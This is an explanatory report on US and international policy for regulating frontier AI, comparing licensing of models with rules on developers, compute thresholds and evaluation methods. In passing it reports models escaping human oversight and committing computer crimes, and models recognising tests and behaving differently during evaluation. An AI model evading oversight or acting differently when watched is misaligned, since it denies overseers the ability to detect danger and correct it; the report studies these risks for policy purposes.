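# Should AI Regulation Target High-Risk Capabilities or Developers' General Practices?

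## What is the choice between regulating capabilities and regulating developers?

Frontier AI regulation is law that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Its purpose is to prevent severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, without hindering a useful technology too much. Lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate the models or their developers, meaning the companies or other bodies that train them. They could require a regulator's approval before any company releases a model with certain capabilities, or they could set rules for how developers assess risks, protect their secrets and use their computing power.

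The dispute goes back to 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill built around the computing power used to train a model. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. Congress has passed nothing comparable. By December 2026, though, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills there, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and would allow the government to block dangerous models.

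### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then be used in many applications. Its examples, from March 2025, included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. By June 2026, the models causing concern in Washington were Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

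That turnover makes "frontier" hard to define, as Toner and Fist noted in 2023 after running a series of workshops on frontier regulation. People use the word for models that push past what AI could do before, and also for any model above some level of risk. A model stops being frontier in the first sense once better ones overtake it, but it always remains frontier in the second, so that category grows every year. Toner and Fist thought the first definition was more workable for regulation, though they granted that risk was the reason to regulate at all.

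Few companies can afford to develop frontier AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that these systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each and that five to ten American firms develop them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* names five companies covered by SB 53, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Bommasani and colleagues' list of frontier models adds models from Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

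Laws often identify frontier models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which policy papers often wrongly describe as a speed. A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips running continuously would take about twelve days.

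Training compute appeals to lawmakers as a measure because, for a given type of model, more compute has tended to mean more capability, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that this connection has weakened as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and on giving a model more computing power while it answers.

### The risks in dispute

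The argument concerns a short list of severe harms. All the state bills in the CSIS comparison cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most now add loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's authority and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Under SB 53, a catastrophe means more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage.

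The evidence is uneven across the three. For biological weapons, it is mostly test results and expert warnings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), biosecurity experts have since warned that progress on tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for misuse.

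Cyber risk is more concrete. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find, on its own, thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems.

Loss of control was for years the most speculative risk on the list, but it is less so now. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups pointed to recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues say could leave dangerous capabilities undetected before release.

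Toner and Fist observed that discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs do not come mainly from the most advanced AI systems. A law that covered only those systems would therefore miss most of these harms, whether it regulated capabilities or developers.

### Trigger and duty

"Regulate the model" and "regulate the developer" each combine two decisions. The first is the trigger, the test for whether a law applies. The second is the duty, what the law requires of those it covers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, also separates a regime's scope from its requirements, and adds a third decision, the choice of regulator.

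A trigger is usually a threshold, and the law applies to whoever exceeds it. American law already has thresholds for both companies and products. The Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, whatever they sell. Children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach, and this limit applies to every manufacturer. For AI, a threshold for a company's yearly research spending would be like the bank rule, and a threshold for a model's score on a test of hacking ability would be like the lead rule. Training compute and the cost of a single training run are also measures of the model, even though the company pays for the run.

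Duties can also apply to a whole company or to a single model. A safety framework is a developer's written, company-wide account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. A model card is released with a particular model and describes it. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that federal drafts would require both.

Either kind of trigger can go with either kind of duty, so there are four combinations. The table below lists Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three bills in Congress, alongside three designs that Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch.

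| | Duty attaches to the model | Duty attaches to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model trigger** | An advanced model needs government approval before release (the MONITOR Act) | Any company that has trained one model with 10^26 FLOP must meet company-wide rules, for instance on detecting insider threats |
| **Developer trigger** | A company above a spending threshold must publish an up-to-date specification of intended behaviour for every model it offers the public | A company that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

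Much of the practical room for compromise lies in the mixed cells, which are easy to overlook. In the top right, a single large model brings a company under the law, but the rules cover the company's practices, such as how it vets its staff. In the bottom left, the rules cover models, but nobody has to decide whether an update produced a "new" model to know who must comply.

Actual statutes combine these approaches. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large" frontier developer. The heavier obligations therefore depend on both the model's training compute and the company's revenue. The duties also apply to both companies and models. Large developers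 must publish a company-wide framework, while every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

A third option, use-based regulation, governs what people do with an AI system, such as screening job applicants or setting insurance terms, regardless of which model they use or who trained it. The European Union's AI Act partly takes this approach, for example by banning most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the entity-based proposal, discusses that ban in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*.

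### Two versions of the developer approach

Some people who want to regulate developers want rules about risk management and governance. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that under SB 53, a large developer's framework must define the point at which a model may pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer must review its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Requirements for independent auditors, whistleblower protection and secure storage of model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) also fall into this category. These rules let a company build what it likes, provided it manages the danger competently.

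Others want control over compute, incentives and access to resources, which affect how fast a company can advance and what it gains by doing so. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, includes two such measures. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, require companies to stay within limits on the inputs to frontier development or on the growth of capabilities. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would change the financial reward for moving quickly.

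Regulators could also control access to hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the newest AI chips available only to developers that join a regulatory scheme. Toner and Fist considered a milder measure, requiring the owners of large data centres to verify their biggest customers' identities.

The two versions can share a trigger but still be very different laws. A company could comply with every governance rule in SB 53 while doubling its training compute each year. A cap on compute would stop the doubling but wouldn't, by itself, address a careless security team.

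### The main positions

Schiff wants advanced models to be licensed before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers, with a smaller role for rules based on models or uses. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, advise against generic company thresholds such as headcount and see more promise in tests of a model's risk and measures of its impact. According to a California Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

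In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want the government to set standards and place federal evaluators inside the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies also want binding government standards, and mandatory independent evaluation of both the models and how companies develop them. The Trump administration has sought a light national law that would override state rules, though Hashim and colleagues regard its current practice as effectively release licensing.

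Two other proposals prioritize the pace of development. A bill from Representative Whitesides's office would have CAISI track how far AI systems are taking over AI research, and supports international work on tools for deliberately slowing that process. Senator Bernie Sanders would go furthest, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

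### How to compare the approaches

The first of four tests for judging these proposals is whether they cover the risk, since a law that misses the source of the harm fails however well it is administered. Requiring a licence to release a model does not cover one that its developer uses only internally, and a rule that applies only to companies that spend a billion dollars misses a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

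To enforce a rule, officials need to be able to tell which companies it covers and whether they comply. Bommasani and colleagues ask when the quantity used to decide coverage becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. A developer can estimate training compute in advance but can't evaluate a model until it exists, which is too late for a rule about how to train it. Outside checks matter because a law may have little effect if each company decides for itself whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues see this problem in an earlier AI policy in New York.

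Regulation's burden on innovation includes paperwork, delayed releases and research that never starts. Who bears the burden matters as well as its size, because requirements that a large company hardly notices could put a start-up out of business.

The last test is durability, or how long a law keeps covering the right targets as the technology changes. Legislators have begun to plan for this. According to JD Supra, the California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. In the EU, the European AI Office can directly designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

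## How would licensing high-risk AI systems work?

A licensing law makes an activity unlawful until a regulator approves it. In the United States, companies need such approval to sell a new drug or build a new type of airliner. No federal statute requires it for AI, but proposals since 2023, and the licensing rules they borrow from other industries, suggest a fairly consistent procedure that begins before a model exists and continues after its release.

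### From notice to suspension

A developer planning a large training run would first notify the regulator, stating how much computing power it will use, where the run will take place and how it will protect the finished weights from theft. Because nobody knows yet exactly what the model will be able to do, the regulator has to judge from the size of the run, the abilities of the developer's previous model and the quality of the developer's security. The regulator also needs a way to find developers who don't notify it, probably through chip sellers and data-centre owners. The rules can also give the regulator a short period after notification to block the run. Similarly, an American company that wants to test a new drug on people files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can start after thirty days unless the agency objects.

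Once there is a model to test, evaluators might have it attack a simulated computer network or give it laboratory problems that a weapon-maker would need to solve. They need a version without its trained refusals, because otherwise a low score could mean only that the model declined to help. They also need enough time and computing power to draw out its best performance, and a way to tell whether it recognized the test and behaved differently. Even then, a model that fails a task may succeed later, after someone connects it to better tools.

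Test scores alone are not enough to decide whether a release is acceptable, so the developer would also submit a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. A developer might concede that its model can plan a cyberattack but argue that its filters stop almost all such requests and its staff would catch the rest. To check that argument, the regulator would need to know who tried to get past the filters, how long they had, and what would happen if someone stole the model and ran it without filters.

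The regulator then decides whether to allow the model's release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release, with many models falling in between and needing extra safeguards. The statute has to specify what justifies a refusal and how a developer can challenge one. American drug law, for example, requires the FDA to refuse a drug if the tests do not show that it is safe or if there is too little evidence that it works, and allows the company to demand a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

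A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework under which CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute wrote that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If developers instead had to wait for an answer, an understaffed office could halt releases across the whole industry.

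Approval can carry conditions. The regulator might let a developer offer a model through its own servers but not publish the weights, or require identity checks on customers who want help with virology. Developers often update their models, so the licence also has to specify which changes need fresh approval, and the regulator has to learn enough about each update to tell whether the original tests still apply.

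After release, the developer would report serious incidents and any newly discovered abilities. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information appears. Deciding what counts as a reportable incident is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

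If something goes badly wrong, the regulator can suspend the licence. The developer can then switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although businesses that built products on it will lose them. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone may have a copy, so the decision to allow its release is effectively permanent.

### Licences to train, to release and to operate

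A regulator could require a licence to develop a model or a licence to deploy it. Anderljung and colleagues, who make this distinction, say that either licence could cover the activity or the company carrying it out.

| Licence | What needs permission | What the regulator can examine | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | A large training run | The planned compute, security and earlier models | Abilities that nobody predicted |
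| To release | Offering a finished model to others | The model and its safeguards | Theft or internal use before release |
| To operate | Developing frontier models at all | The company's management, security and record | A dangerous model from a well-run company |

A regulator has the most evidence when it licenses a model's release, because the model exists and evaluators can test it. But Anderljung and colleagues thought a release licence might not be enough. Before release, someone could steal or leak the model, and developers often try models on their own staff and on paid testers. Developers may never sell some models, because they use them to make inventions and sell those instead. A licence to train could therefore require good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

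The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would control AI development itself. It would permanently ban superintelligence, and it would pause advanced AI development until a new regulatory department has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Laboratories would then need a permit to work on "advanced" AI, a term that the head of the department could redefine as the technology changes. They would also have to open their data centres and computer systems to the department. The worst offenders could face twenty years in prison, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

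A licence to operate is more like a bank's charter. The regulator examines the company once, then continues to inspect it and can withdraw permission if management becomes careless. The licence covers work on unreleased models, and nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. It provides much less evidence about whether a particular model is safe. Aviation regulators use both approaches, certifying each aircraft design and separately certifying the airlines that fly it.

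### From the 2023 proposals to the MONITOR Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed AI licensing in September 2023. Their framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, covered developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. They would also have to register information about their models, but most of the conditions concerned how the company worked, so the licence would have covered a company's operations as much as its model releases.

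In the summer of 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, treated licensing as one of several options. Governments could also encourage voluntary certification, or let a supervisor publicize violations, impose fines and bar offenders from the market. Those penalties come after a violation, whereas a licence requirement can stop a release beforehand. The group still wanted to reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and warned that it could overburden developers of the models that existed then. Evidence of serious cyber capabilities has since made the first condition easier to meet. Whether other rules are inadequate is harder to judge, because the main American example of a lighter law, SB 53, dates only from 2025.

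Hawley and Blumenthal later followed the framework with a bill that would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Testers would attack models with methods as sophisticated as those people use to defeat safeguards in practice, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Another bill in Congress would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and companies that rent out computing power. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a law that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill that month, according to *AI panic sparks rare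 bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

A power to block releases is weaker than a licence because release stays lawful until the government acts, so officials have to notice the danger in time. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, would instead require developers to get approval before releasing the most advanced models. According to Hashim and colleagues, independent verification organizations would evaluate the models for the bill's Commerce Department regulator, and states could keep stronger laws.

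Relying on outside evaluators separates the technical work from the legal decision. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet, so just funding CAISI to run them would not work. It was arguing for an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, in which the government would license the verifiers and not the models. To block a product that a verifier found too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general would have to persuade a court. The MONITOR Act instead requires the developer to wait for approval.

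If developers choose and pay private verifiers, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. The SAFE AI Act's federal evaluators would avoid this problem, but the government would need many more skilled officials.

### China's filing system

China already requires many AI services to get approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice include most general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials call the process a filing, but it works much like a licence because they test the service themselves and can hold back its release.

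Under a technical standard issued in 2024, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. Reviewers sample the model's answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

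China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, an increase of about 15 a month. An app that only calls an already registered model goes through a lighter procedure. A government can therefore review AI services before release on a large scale, and Chinese developers have kept producing strong models under this system.

But the Chinese tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. Officials can check for forbidden answers by asking the chatbot questions. Showing that nobody can use it to break into a power company's network takes much more work, and testers can still miss a method that works. The measures also exempt research and development that does not provide a service to the public, so they do not cover a company's internal use of its most capable model.

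### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licensing often compare it with drug approval, but a general-purpose model is harder to evaluate than a drug. A clinical trial works because it measures the outcome the regulator cares about, in the patients who would take the drug, at a particular dose and for a particular disease. The approved pill then stays the same. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, users keep finding new ones after release, and its developer can change it every few weeks. Evaluators also can't run a trial of the worst outcomes, so they test whether a model can do some of the steps towards a weapon and infer the rest.

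Aircraft certification depends on measurement too. Under American rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one chance in a billion per flight hour. They can estimate such small probabilities because they know how metal fatigues and how often each component breaks, and investigators have studied crashes for decades. There is no comparable way to calculate the probability that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe.

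Delegating evaluation also carried risks in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and FAA staff did not fully understand a new flight-control program that contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The MONITOR Act would use verifiers from outside the developer, but the regulator would still need staff who could tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

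Nuclear licensing offers a better precedent for controlling the early stages. Under the traditional American procedure, a utility needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The regulator keeps inspectors at every operating plant. A large data centre is somewhat like a reactor because it is expensive, fixed in place and hard to hide, but a thief could carry away a copy of the weights of a model trained there on a few drives.

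Anderljung and colleagues give two less familiar examples of approval at the development stage. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they fly, even for testing, and operate under restrictions. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security risk assessments and accept inspections. The pathogen rules fit frontier AI best because they don't require a laboratory to prove that a pathogen such as anthrax is safe. The regulator only has to decide whether the laboratory can be trusted with it, which doesn't require the precise measurements that drug and aircraft approval depend on. The pathogen rules are therefore a better precedent for licensing AI companies than for certifying their models.

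### The argument for licensing, and the objections

The main argument for licensing is that it requires developers to show that a model is acceptably safe before they release it, with any doubt counting against release. Without licensing, the government has to show that the model is dangerous, although the developer holds most of the evidence and can release the model while officials are still investigating. The difference matters most when harm would be irreversible, because a fine cannot undo a pandemic or recall published weights. Even a very large company might also be unable to pay for the damage.

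Critics can answer that nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe. A regulator that strictly required such proof would approve nothing, and relaxing the requirement until every system passed would make licensing a formality. Drug regulators avoid this problem by requiring that benefits outweigh known risks, rather than requiring absolute safety. An AI regulator could do the same, but Congress would have to specify how much risk is acceptable, and there is still little evidence for applying that standard. Another drawback is that licensing would cause delays whatever standard Congress chose.

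A release licence would not cover internal use, which matters because an unreleased model could still escape its developer's control or speed up the development of its successors. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders in September 2026 that models need more examination before both internal deployment and public release. The SAFE AI Act would require testing at both points. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for eighteen months, though emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

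The licence could be extended to internal use, but this would be difficult because internal use, unlike a public release, often has no clear start date. Researchers start trying out a model while it is still in training and gradually give it more to do. A regulator could require a licence at a clear event, such as the first time a model can change the company's code without a person's approval. But it would then need people or records inside the company to know when that happened, and the licence would begin to resemble supervision of the developer.

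Lack of expertise is a worse problem for a licensing office than for other regulators, because companies need its approval and an office that can't judge a safety case has to approve it on trust or delay it. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found no robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and defenders of private verifiers were still making that point in 2026. Charging developers fees would help. Drug companies' fees fund much of the FDA's review work, and AI developers could easily afford to do the same. Hiring experts would be harder than raising money, since most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

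The last objection is constitutional. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before speech or publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code on this ground, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court ruled. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. A third agreed in 2001 but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

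Because of that distinction, a licensing rule based on a model's hacking ability has a better chance in court than one based on a chatbot's opinions. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights or its answers count as speech. Publishing weights resembles publishing code, so open-weight developers probably have the strongest claim to free-speech protection, while a company selling access to a model on its own servers looks more like an ordinary business.

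If a court treated release as speech, licensing could lose its main advantage. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a judge must review any ban promptly. Applied to AI, that rule would shift the burden of proving that a model is dangerous back to the government. A licence to train would be easier to defend because it restricts the use of a very large amount of computing power before there is anything to publish.

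## Can a law define a dangerous model in advance?

Ideally, a law on AI models would cover only the dangerous ones, and developers would know whether it applied before paying for a training run. No available threshold achieves both. Bommasani and colleagues divide possible thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact.

| Threshold | Possible measure | When it is known | Main difficulty |
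|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees or revenue | Before training | Some leading AI companies have few employees, while huge firms in other industries only dabble in AI |
| Cost | Training compute, or the price of a training run | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Only loosely related to danger |
| Model | Score on a test of, say, finding software flaws | After training | People disagree about which tests to trust |
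| Impact | Number of users | After release | Developers of open-weight models often can't count their users |

Each kind suits a different purpose. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few employees. If they worry about much of the economy depending on one model, they can count its users, just as the EU counts users of online platforms and puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million a month. For weapons and cyberattacks, the natural measure is what the model can do.

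### Counting the operations

Most existing thresholds use training compute. For a language model, one line of arithmetic gives a good estimate:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

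A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of California's threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3 405B was close to this example. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts its pre-training at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

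A regulator can check the figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the speed each one achieves and the running time. If 16,000 chips each manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they will reach 3.6 × 10^25 in about 65 days. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates made in these two ways, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference hardly matters when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them could reveal undercounting.

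Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross the threshold.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active ones. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then built its R1 reasoning model from V3, and even with the extra training, the total was probably less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A law that relied on that threshold alone would have missed R1, which Bommasani and colleagues included in their list of frontier models.

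Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP in a list running to about mid-2025. Only two had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The largest training run Epoch AI has found since then is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There are only projections for a more recent total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

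These counts are rough because many companies don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI couldn't give a figure for eight of the 33 models. It estimated some others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute it knew. A regulator couldn't enforce a threshold with estimates like these and would need records from the developers or the companies that rent them chips.

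### Why compute has become a weaker guide

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the problem hard to ignore. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Its scores improved with more of this training and with more computing power during use, or inference. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with about 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. A smaller and cheaper version, o1-mini, solved 70 percent.

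Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well over the EU's threshold of 10^25. It thinks o1 was probably above the threshold too, because OpenAI likely built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but that o1-mini was probably below. Yet o1-mini solved nearly six times as many problems as GPT-4o. It knew less about the world and was worse at some other tasks, but finding a way into a computer network also takes long chains of reasoning.

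*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute could break compute thresholds altogether, since it might raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it. A model of GPT-4's generation might make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute until researchers found better ways to use it, but those methods have been improving. A law can't simply add inference compute to the training total, because training compute is fixed before release, whereas each customer decides how much compute to use on a question. The same model could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, no existing threshold regime imposes any duty based on inference compute.

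Reinforcement learning has also changed how capable a model becomes from a given amount of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, which came after pre-training, took only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek spent around 20 percent of R1's budget after pre-training and got a disproportionate improvement in reasoning. Erben and colleagues admit that they would not have predicted this shift a year earlier.

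Small models can also learn from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's compute total can be tiny even though it benefits from the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data, meaning text written by another model. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute. Small models still seem less flexible than larger ones across different subjects, so a good score in one area doesn't mean the student matches its teacher overall.

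A developer can also make several models work together. One might plan an attack, dozens of copies of another might try different parts of it, and a third might check the results. Together they may succeed at something none of them could do alone, but a law that applies a threshold to each model separately might cover none of them.

Compute can also overstate a model's capabilities, because a company may spend a lot on computing and spend it badly. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but the model was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* One suspected reason is that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

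### What belongs in the total

Even where compute is a fair guide to danger, someone has to decide which operations to count. The choice can matter a lot when a model trains on synthetic data. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Training takes about six, so a student model with 8 billion parameters needs only 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train on all of them. Counting the compute used to generate the data makes the student's total almost eighteen times as large.

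The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count it only if the developer produced the data for that model, in response to what the model could already do, and would leave out standard datasets that anyone could reuse. Their test case is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 500 times as much compute as learning from it, so a rule that left out the search would have missed nearly all the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same issue, since the model generates many attempted answers and learns from their scores.

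Developers also abandon some training runs and carry out many small experiments before a large run. What they learn improves the final model, but Erben and colleagues' rule would generally exclude this computation because it doesn't adjust that model's parameters. If the developer resumed an abandoned run from its saved weights, the earlier computation would count.

A training-compute threshold is harder to apply to continual learning, in which a company keeps training a model after release. The model's total compute keeps growing, so it could cross the threshold with no launch to prompt a review. The regulator would have to decide how often to check.

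Expert advice on which compute to count has changed quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added very little and developers repeat it many times. The EU study, which Heim co-wrote a year later, would count everything that adjusts the final model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. For convenience, developers could leave minor operations out of their detailed records if these made up less than 20 percent of the total. Any rule that excludes some operations will give developers a reason to shift work into them.

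### Testing for the capability itself

A law could define a dangerous model by its capabilities instead of the compute used to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did this in its main definition. It covered models that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and models that someone could easily modify to reach that level. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from LawAI, notes that judging whether a model fits such a description is less objective than counting its FLOP.

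To turn the description into a test, evaluators first work out how the harm would happen and where people get stuck. For a biological weapon, the obstacle might be understanding why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. They could then give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. For hacking, they could give the model a copy of real software with a known flaw, ask it to write a program that exploits the flaw, and have a computer check whether the program works.

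Someone then has to choose the score that counts as dangerous. No experiment can determine that score, because it depends on how many people would misuse the model, what defences exist and how much risk the public will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats capabilities as an imperfect stand-in for risk, though a closer one than compute.

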